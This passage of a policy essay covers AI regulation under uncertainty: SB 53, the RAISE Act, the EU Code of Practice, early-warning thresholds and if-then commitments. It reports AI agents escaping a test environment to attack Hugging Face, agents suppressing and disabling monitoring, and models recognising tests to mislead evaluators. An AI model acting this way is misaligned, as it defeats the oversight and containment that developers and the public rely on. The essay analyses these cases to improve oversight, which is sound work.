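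The phrase "highly committal" contains the beginning of an answer. Let F be the loss from adopting a measure when the risk isn't real, and M the loss from failing to adopt it when the risk is real. If no better evidence is coming, the measure is worth adopting when the probability of a real risk is above

F / (F + M)

The protective measure in the earlier worked example cost 4 and cut the harm from 100 to 20. F is therefore 4, and M is 76, which is the 80 of extra harm minus the 4 saved. The table compares this measure with two invented alternatives that cut the harm by the same amount.

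| Measure | F | M | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 4 | 4 | 76 | 5% |
| Costs 4, but the government recovers 90% if the risk proves unreal | 0.4 | 76 | 0.5% |
| Costs 40 | 40 | 40 | 50% |

The standard of proof should therefore be higher for measures that cost more or are harder to undo. It should also be higher when better evidence is likely to arrive in time. In the earlier example, the option of preparing well raised the standard from 5% to 15.6%. The standard should be lower when the possible harm is larger. If the measure that costs 40 prevented ten times as much harm, a probability of 5% would be enough. People who fear human extinction can therefore logically support a ban even when others find the evidence for it thin.

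A ban on a whole class of models should require strong evidence, because it places a heavy burden on companies and users, and researchers may never make up the lost time. Limiting one dangerous function to vetted users is less of a burden and easier to reverse, so it should require less. Reporting duties should require little evidence. Casper and colleagues call the possible harm from registering models with the government "practically negligible", since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That argument is convincing for registration but less so for independent testing, which takes time before a release and gives more people access to valuable secrets.

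A process rule prevents harm only if someone learns something from it and acts, so low cost alone does not justify it. Suppose a disclosure rule costs 0.1 in the worked example and raises the chance of timely evidence from 30% to 40%. The rule is then better than waiting if the probability that the risk is real is above about 1.3%. If the rule raises the chance of timely evidence only to 31%, that probability has to be above about 13%, and at that level the government would do better to adopt the protective measure at once. Supporters of a reporting rule don't have to prove that the risk is real, but they should be able to name a decision that the reports could change.

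### Five ways to produce evidence

Newsom had asked for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month of the veto, and it appeared in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the 2024 call, was one of the report's two lead writers. The report quotes the evidence dilemma in full and cites gaps in the evidence as its reason for examining rules that would fill them. It also accepts that simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons can count as evidence alongside observed damage, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm.

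**Safety frameworks.** In a published framework, a company explains which capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards it will use. Outsiders can then compare companies and notice when one weakens its promises. This information was scarce when the report appeared. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about what their models do once people use them. Most leading companies already have a framework, so publishing one takes little extra work. But a company may set the wrong thresholds or ignore its own framework. Fining companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to make those promises vague.

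**Incident reports** can reveal problems that no tester thought to look for. In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the federal regulator, and authorities in several industries also study near misses. A broad duty to report can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports, but narrowing it means missing early warnings. Reports also miss any harm that nobody notices or traces back to AI, and a developer may never hear how people misuse an open-weight model on their own computers.

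**Whistleblower protections** can help employees disclose what their company has decided to keep quiet. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many existing protections apply only to violations of the law, so they may not cover an employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy. Covering contractors too would add potential witnesses, but companies would need more reporting channels. Even strong protections will produce little evidence if no one with the relevant knowledge is willing to risk their career.

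Outside evaluators have no product to sell, and together they have far more people and a wider range of expertise than a company's own team. They still depend on the company for access to unreleased models. To judge their results, readers need to know how long they had, what they could examine, who paid them and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results. Without these details, a short test can look like proof that a model is safe. A model that recognises it is being tested can also mislead outside evaluators as easily as the developer's own.

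**Protection for independent researchers.** Companies' terms of service often forbid the methods for finding safety flaws, so a researcher who gets around a model's safeguards to study them may lose access or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor" like the one some security researchers have. A safe harbor would cost the public almost nothing. Its rules would have to keep criminals from posing as researchers and give developers time to fix a flaw before researchers publish it. Researchers also need a way to warn several companies at once, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. A safe harbor would do little to help the study of unreleased models, which most researchers cannot access.

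### From the California report to SB 53

The report did not endorse any bill. Three weeks after its publication, Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow its recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. They also have to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers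 also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal dangers before the public can use a model.

SB 53 selects models by computing power, as SB 1047 did, so Newsom's point about small but dangerous models still applies. But wrongly including a developer does less harm, because the developer has to write reports rather than meet state safety standards. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions. This makes an outdated threshold less likely to persist, though only the legislature can change it.

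SB 53 includes three of the five measures: safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It does not require outside evaluation, but developers must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, if at all. The law contains no safe harbor for independent researchers.

Lawmakers also weakened the bill shortly before passing it. Their amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

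The last of these changes matters most for the evidence dilemma. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of incident count only after harm has occurred, so the state learns of them too late to prevent that harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

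The whistleblower rules have a similar weakness. They protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who sees something alarming has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that the late amendments left too few people with protection. Employees who do qualify can report anonymously inside the company and receive monthly updates. If they show that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

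Opinions of the law depend largely on what people want it to do. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for choosing disclosure over advance approval and for giving lawmakers information to help them write better rules later. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both are right, since a reporting law easily passes the test of low cost, but its value depends on whether the reports are true and complete.

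### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53, particularly after the changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing it in December 2025. But it gives companies less time to report incidents, and it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those companies.

The European Union relies on its AI Act, a binding law, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. The code describes one way to comply with the Act, and companies that do not sign it must still meet the Act's requirements. The table compares the American laws with the code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to models that pose "systemic risk".

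| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | The AI Act's duties began in August 2025, and its powers to fine these developers in August 2026 |
| Safety documents | Public framework and risk summaries | Public framework | Detailed framework and model report for the EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
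| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, while the maximum for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Signatories of the code must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can show that a model is similar to one already found safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The European rules should therefore produce more evidence, but much of it goes to officials. Less of it reaches journalists and academics, who Bommasani and colleagues say are often the first to identify harm.

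The gap between the American and European approaches may narrow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks in the three states' laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It also notes that the federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI. California has begun to address the lack of verification. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a state register of auditors.

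### What the rules had produced by December 2026

*Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with Scott Singer and 11 others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma and a "critical first step". It recommends building up California's evaluation capacity and making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors had also worked on the California report, so they know the law well but are not detached from it. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.

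The largest test so far began in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from the environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack that month and published a report in August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

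If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents at most. The suit seeks penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law and an end to an alleged public nuisance. It is doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been injured, so the attack was probably reportable only if it counted as a model deceiving its developer, which lawyers could dispute. OpenAI, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If that is true, it is another reason to collect reports of near misses from all of them.

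Bonta also argues that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI was not transparent, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. Still, the case shows how the power to demand documents differs from a duty to report defined events. Investigators can ask about events that nobody thought to define, though they usually start asking after something has gone wrong.

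Companies have also voluntarily given outsiders more access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to what its own employees have. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

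Embedded evaluators can examine internal models, question staff and stay long enough to follow up on what they find. But access produces evidence only if they look in the right place, understand what they see and can tell others. OpenAI had complete access to its own agents, yet Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that the agents had left the test environment. The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because they work for the state and banks cannot send them away. METR now works inside both companies, so it may overlook the same problem in both.

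On 18 November, California published recommendations for further AI safety laws, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Lawmakers who take them up will soon have the first official figures from SB 53. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send them an anonymised, combined report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. If the figures are low, lawmakers will need to find out whether little went wrong or whether the law's definition of an incident excluded most of what did.

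## Building an early-warning system

Incident reports mostly describe what has already gone wrong. An early-warning system should show that a dangerous capability is approaching while there is still time to respond. In the worked example, it would raise q, the chance that evidence about a real risk arrives in time. Building one takes five steps, in this order:

1. Describe the path from an AI model to the harm.
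2. Choose an indicator that moves before the harm occurs.
3. Set an alert threshold below the dangerous level.
4. Decide how often to test.
5. Name the people who will receive the alert and what they will then do.

### From a path to harm to an indicator

Google DeepMind calls its tests for this purpose "early warning evaluations". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets capability thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. The thresholds cover cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, AI's ability to do AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Google added lower levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

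Which test results matter depends on the path to harm. As the large laboratory trial suggested, a model's score on a biology quiz is a poor sign of whether novices will succeed with its help. On one such quiz, used by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and AISI reports that models have since far surpassed them. Further gains on the quiz would give little warning of harm. AISI therefore also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and help when an experiment fails.

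An early-warning test should also measure what outsiders could do with a model. Google gives its models tools and extra computing power during the tests, to approximate the systems that outsiders will build with them. For AI research, Google may also look at how much AI is speeding up the company's own work, because it doubts that outsiders will try much harder than it does to use AI this way. That indicator comes from real use, so the evaluation gap affects it less.

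AISI has tested models for hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The most useful indicator for early warning is the "time horizon" for hacking. Testers give a model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human expert would need, and find the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The result, in hours, can keep growing, unlike a quiz score, which stops at 100%.

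In practice, the length of the available tasks also limits the time horizon that can be measured. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks, even though AISI limited how much text they could process. Without that limit, AISI could not have calculated a time horizon.

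AISI was already using harder tests, which have models attack simulated company networks in many steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes a 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. These simulations come closer to the feared harm, but they leave out the defenders a real company would have. Anyone who relies on an indicator needs to have a replacement ready before models reach the top of its scale.

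### How far below the danger level the alert should sit

Suppose, for illustration, that the indicator doubles every 4 months, a response takes 6 months and testers run their tests every 3 months. In April 2026, British ministers cited roughly the same doubling time for hacking, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*.

In the worst case, AI passes the alert threshold the day after a test, and nobody notices for 3 months. The response then takes another 6, so the system needs 9 months of lead time. The indicator doubles 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 times in those months, which gives

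alert threshold = danger level ÷ 2^2.25 ≈ 0.21 × danger level

The alert therefore belongs at about a fifth of the danger level. If the danger level were a hacking task that takes an expert 100 hours, the alert would go off at one that takes 21 hours.

This calculation assumes smooth progress. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, and a jump of that size would use up most of the 9-month lead time at once. Adding 7 months makes the lead time 16 months, or four doublings, which lowers the alert threshold to a sixteenth of the danger level, or about 6 hours in the example. AISI's 12-hour tasks would be long enough to detect a model at 6 hours but not one at 21 hours.

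The pace of progress makes a large difference to the result:

| The indicator doubles every | Alert threshold for 9 months' lead time | Alert threshold with 7 more months for a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 46% of the danger level | 25% |
| 4.7 months | 27% | 9% |
| 4 months | 21% | 6% |
| 2 months | 4% | 0.4% |

The top two rows use real estimates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 8 months as estimated in November 2025 and 4.7 months as estimated in February 2026. If a government had set its alert at 46% of the danger level in November, AI advancing at the faster pace would have gone from the alert level to the danger level in 5.3 months. If testers noticed 3 months late, the government would have had 2.3 months for a response that takes 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they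 marked a new, faster trend.

Testers should therefore re-estimate the pace after every round and adjust the threshold to match. Google, for example, may test more often or change the alert thresholds if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" has become too small. But if current models already exceed the new threshold, the alert is overdue and the response should start at once.

A government can also shorten the lead time it needs. In this example, testing monthly instead of quarterly would cut it from 9 months to 7 and allow an alert at 30% of the danger level. Preparing the response in advance, so that it takes 3 months instead of 6, would help more. It would cut the lead time from 9 months to 6 and allow an alert at 35%.

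Developers can schedule tests at regular intervals or around the release of new models. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Under its current framework, it fully assesses a new frontier model before the first external release and checks later versions more lightly. This schedule suits dangers that arise when outsiders use a model, but works less well for dangers inside the company, such as agents that escape from a test. Google says that it also manages risk during development "as appropriate", which leaves the timing to its own judgement.

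The release of a closed model can serve as a warning to governments. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. When a company releases a closed model with a worrying skill, a government can expect that anyone will be able to download a similar one about half a year later. A response that takes 6 months may therefore be too slow, even if it starts on the day of the release.

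### What to do when most alarms are false

Suppose that 10% of feared risks are real, and that the alarm sounds for 90% of the real ones and 20% of the others. Out of 100 feared risks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not real | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

Only 9 of the 27 alarms, or one in three, are right. The test is fairly good, but unreal risks outnumber real ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. An alarm still raises the probability that a risk is real from 10% to 33%, while silence lowers it to 1.4%.

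The right response can depend on that probability. In the earlier worked example, the measure that cost 4 was worth adopting above a probability of 5%, or above 15.6% for a government that could prepare well instead. The measure that cost 40 was worth adopting only above 50%. One alarm therefore justifies the cheaper measure but not the expensive one. The alarm should lead to an immediate second test and to steps that are easy to reverse, such as restricting one dangerous function to vetted users.

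If a second, independent test with the same error rates also gives an alarm, the probability rises to 69%, enough for the expensive measure. But requiring two alarms means missing 19% of real risks instead of 10%. If the second test takes 3 months, the required lead time also grows from 9 months to 12, so the alert has to be set at an eighth of the danger level instead of a fifth. The tests must also be of different kinds, because two quizzes on the same knowledge will probably give the same wrong results, and a model that recognises one may recognise the other.

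A lower alert threshold gives a government more time to act but causes more false alarms. If the alarm sounded for 50% of risks that were not real, instead of 20%, only one alarm in six would be correct. A government that wants a long lead time therefore needs a first response modest enough to repeat through several false alarms. Otherwise officials will start to ignore the alarms, most of which will be false.

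At Google, an alert leads to a closer assessment of the model and a response plan, which usually includes stronger safeguards. If the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may reset the alert threshold. Resetting it makes sense after a false alarm, since every later model would otherwise trigger the alert again. But the company that stands to lose from a true alarm also decides whether the alarm was false. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement, but objects that it still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google could meet much of this objection by having an outside evaluator approve each reset.

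### Who receives the alert

Google says it may involve governments "where appropriate", so officials cannot count on hearing about an alert. In Britain, the testers work for the government, and their results have reached the public quickly. After AISI tested Mythos Preview, ministers wrote to businesses on 15 April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced the model. According to Eastern Eye, they asked company boards to take responsibility for cyber risk, and firms to fix basic weaknesses, obtain a government-backed security certificate and sign up for free threat alerts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

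The NCSC issued another warning on 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

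This advice suits a warning that may be false, because firms that follow it gain something even if AI turns out to add little to the danger. Ministers noted that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as old software and poor passwords. But both warnings were only requests for firms to act. To know whether the system works, the government would also have to measure how many firms acted and how long they took.

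### Forecasts as an indicator

Forecasts could give earlier warning than tests because they don't require the model to exist yet. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind want developers to match each capability threshold to a test score, forecast when a model will reach that score, and have safeguards ready by then. How well this works depends on how accurate the forecast is.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He included his own, which were more bullish than most.

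| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes 3-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Most forecasters: end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
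| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

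Todd explains two of his mistakes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, as is a rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks trivial on an ordinary chart. People who watch an indicator should therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling looks the same size, or they will notice the trend only when little time is left.

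Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI's test results would improve, but they have not shown the same bias about its effects in the world. Most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and those who predicted the results of the laboratory trial expected AI to help novices more than it did. Several of the underestimates may also share one cause, the faster trend, so they count for less than the same number of unrelated errors. The record therefore doesn't justify expecting every feared development sooner. An early-warning system needs forecasts of both test results and real-world effects, because test scores rise before harm occurs and sometimes rise without any harm following.

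For the February 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. They considered it plausible that by 2030 progress would slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI sped up AI research. Almost any test result would fit this range, so it cannot serve as an alarm, but it can help planners choose the alert threshold. They can check what each scenario would require. For example, if acceleration cut the doubling time to 2 months, an alert at a fifth of the danger level would come much too late.

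The same edition also shows how quickly a published measurement goes out of date. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Two months after publication, by Todd's account, the best result on METR's test was 3 hours. The two figures may not use exactly the same measure, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. Forecasts can help a government decide how often to test and how much buffer to leave, but the alarm should depend on fresh test results.

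### The "warning shot" of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, dates the break-in to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and informed the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. One of its teams had seen agents reach the internet in late May, according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone). On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the signals "could have triggered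 an earlier response".

The alarm came in time, and the failure was in the response. This is easy to see in hindsight, and staff who deal with many false alarms will often be right to carry on. But these warnings followed a report METR had published in May on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts. A rule that any unauthorised internet access ends a test would have spared the staff on call a difficult judgement, though it would also have interrupted some tests.

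An alarm that stays silent can mislead too, because AI agents may be able to disable it. According to the Associated Press's account of California's complaint against OpenAI, the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The calculation that silence lowers the probability of a real risk to 1.4% holds only if nobody has tampered with the alarm. Developers therefore need at least one monitor that the agents cannot access.

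Not everyone accepted OpenAI's description of the event as a "warning shot". Thubron notes in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that some people blamed sloppy engineering and others suspected a publicity stunt. If poor isolation was the cause, better isolation may prevent a repeat, but the event is still a warning because a leading developer failed to contain its own agents.

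Companies responded first. OpenAI paused some of its model work, delayed its next model, Astra (since released), and promised stricter isolation and monitoring. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one working with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. But it limited them to the week of the attack and to a few days in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers therefore could not investigate the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warnings, the period that matters most for designing an alarm. OpenAI covered those weeks in its own report.

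In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

Courts had not ruled on the incident by early December. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and California sued in November. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the allegedly risky practices. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the court agrees, companies will have a strong reason both to act on warnings and to record fewer of them.

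The US Congress quickly produced proposals but passed no law. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous model. Another bipartisan group proposed independent audits the same month. In mid-September, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that lawmakers could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By the end of that month, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

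Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and plan to take up AI when their majority begins in January. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found that there was still no consensus on 4 December about what a law should contain. By then, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, which is longer than the doubling time in the lead-time example.

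The proposals have since become more detailed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If tests run every 3 months and an indicator doubles every 4 months, the alert threshold would have to be about a thirty-eighth of the danger level to allow for this delay, even if Congress passed the bill on the day of the alarm. The bill's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, so it is the part that could still work with a lead time of 9 months.

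## Writing measures that take effect when evidence appears

A legislature that starts drafting only after evidence of a risk appears will probably finish too late. It can save time by agreeing in advance on a measure that takes effect only when specified evidence appears. AI companies have tried this since 2023 with if-then commitments, which are promises that a named safeguard will be in place if a model reaches a named capability. The oldest of these, Anthropic's, became hard to apply when the company's models came close to a threshold and it could not tell whether they had crossed it.

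### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. His main example is a commitment about a model that could replace a human expert as an adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment has four parts.

Karnofsky describes a capability that he calls a "tripwire". A model reaches it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Critics can dispute these numbers more easily than a phrase such as "dangerous in biology".

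Researchers cannot directly test whether an AI model would help novices make and release a weapon, because the participants would have to do so. Laboratory trials and quizzes can only approximate that test. Karnofsky also suggests an experiment in which a human expert stands in for a future AI model. Some novices can message the expert while they work, and others cannot. Researchers learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps, and they can turn the novices' questions into automated tests. If even the expert's advice made little difference, the concern about AI assistance would need rethinking.

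The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined person from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

If the safeguards are not ready, the developer does not release the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when a model shows signs of approaching the tripwire. This is the most expensive part of the promise, but without it the developer could release the model first and work on the safeguards later.

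People who disagree about the danger can all support such a commitment. Someone who thinks the capability is close expects strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay only for some tests. A company can also plan its hiring around the date when it expects the capability. But agreement gets harder once a model comes close, because the same people then have to agree on whether the capability has arrived.

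Karnofsky acknowledged that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities, and hoped that regulation would follow once the practices had matured, perhaps within about two years. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared the early commitments to the first version of a software product, released to find its faults. He advised critics to judge a commitment less by its rigor and more by how often the company revised it and whether it resolved the open questions. Frequent revision makes sense for something so new, but it also lets a company weaken its commitments while appearing to improve them.

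### Four kinds of trigger

The trigger for a rule can be a capability, the amount of computing power used in training, an estimate of the overall risk, or an incident.

| Trigger | How early it works | How measurable it is | How quickly it becomes outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts, from the developer's plans | Easy to measure from the developer's records | Quickly, as developers learn to get more from the same computing power |
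| Capability | Once there is a trained or partly trained model to test | Only through tests that stand in for the real task | The tests quickly, the definition more slowly |
| Estimated risk | In principle before training, in practice after tests of the model and its safeguards | Poorly, because experts disagree widely | The limit slowly, each estimate within months |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Easy if somebody notices and reports it | Slowly |

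Training compute is the easiest trigger to measure in advance, but it is the weakest indicator of danger. Estimated risk is closest to what people care about, because it takes account of safeguards, attackers and the help that other tools already give. It is also the easiest trigger for a developer to avoid, since changing an assumption can lower the estimate. Using incidents as triggers requires no forecast, but the first incident may be the catastrophe that the policy was meant to prevent.

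The pause in OpenAI's model work after the attack on Hugging Face shows how an incident can trigger one. Nobody outside the company knew beforehand which incidents would lead to which pauses, though a written rule could have specified this.

A rule can combine triggers for different purposes. Training compute can determine which developers must test their models, measured capabilities can determine which safeguards they need, and an incident can trigger a review of a decision that the tests seemed to settle.

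Even a precise definition of a capability leaves room for argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model can reach it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by plausibly helping to double the rate of AI progress. Suppose that progress normally comes from computing power and efficiency each tripling every year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

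Anthropic's threshold is unusually exact, but it may still be unclear whether the company has crossed it. In November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason. Anthropic's threshold, however, covers capabilities as a whole and compares progress with the fastest sustained rate the company had seen before AI contributed much to the research. METR's estimate therefore does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it is close enough that the conclusion depends largely on who makes the judgement.

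### Safety cases and the burden of doubt

The alternative is to require the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The developer breaks this overall claim into smaller claims and provides evidence for each.

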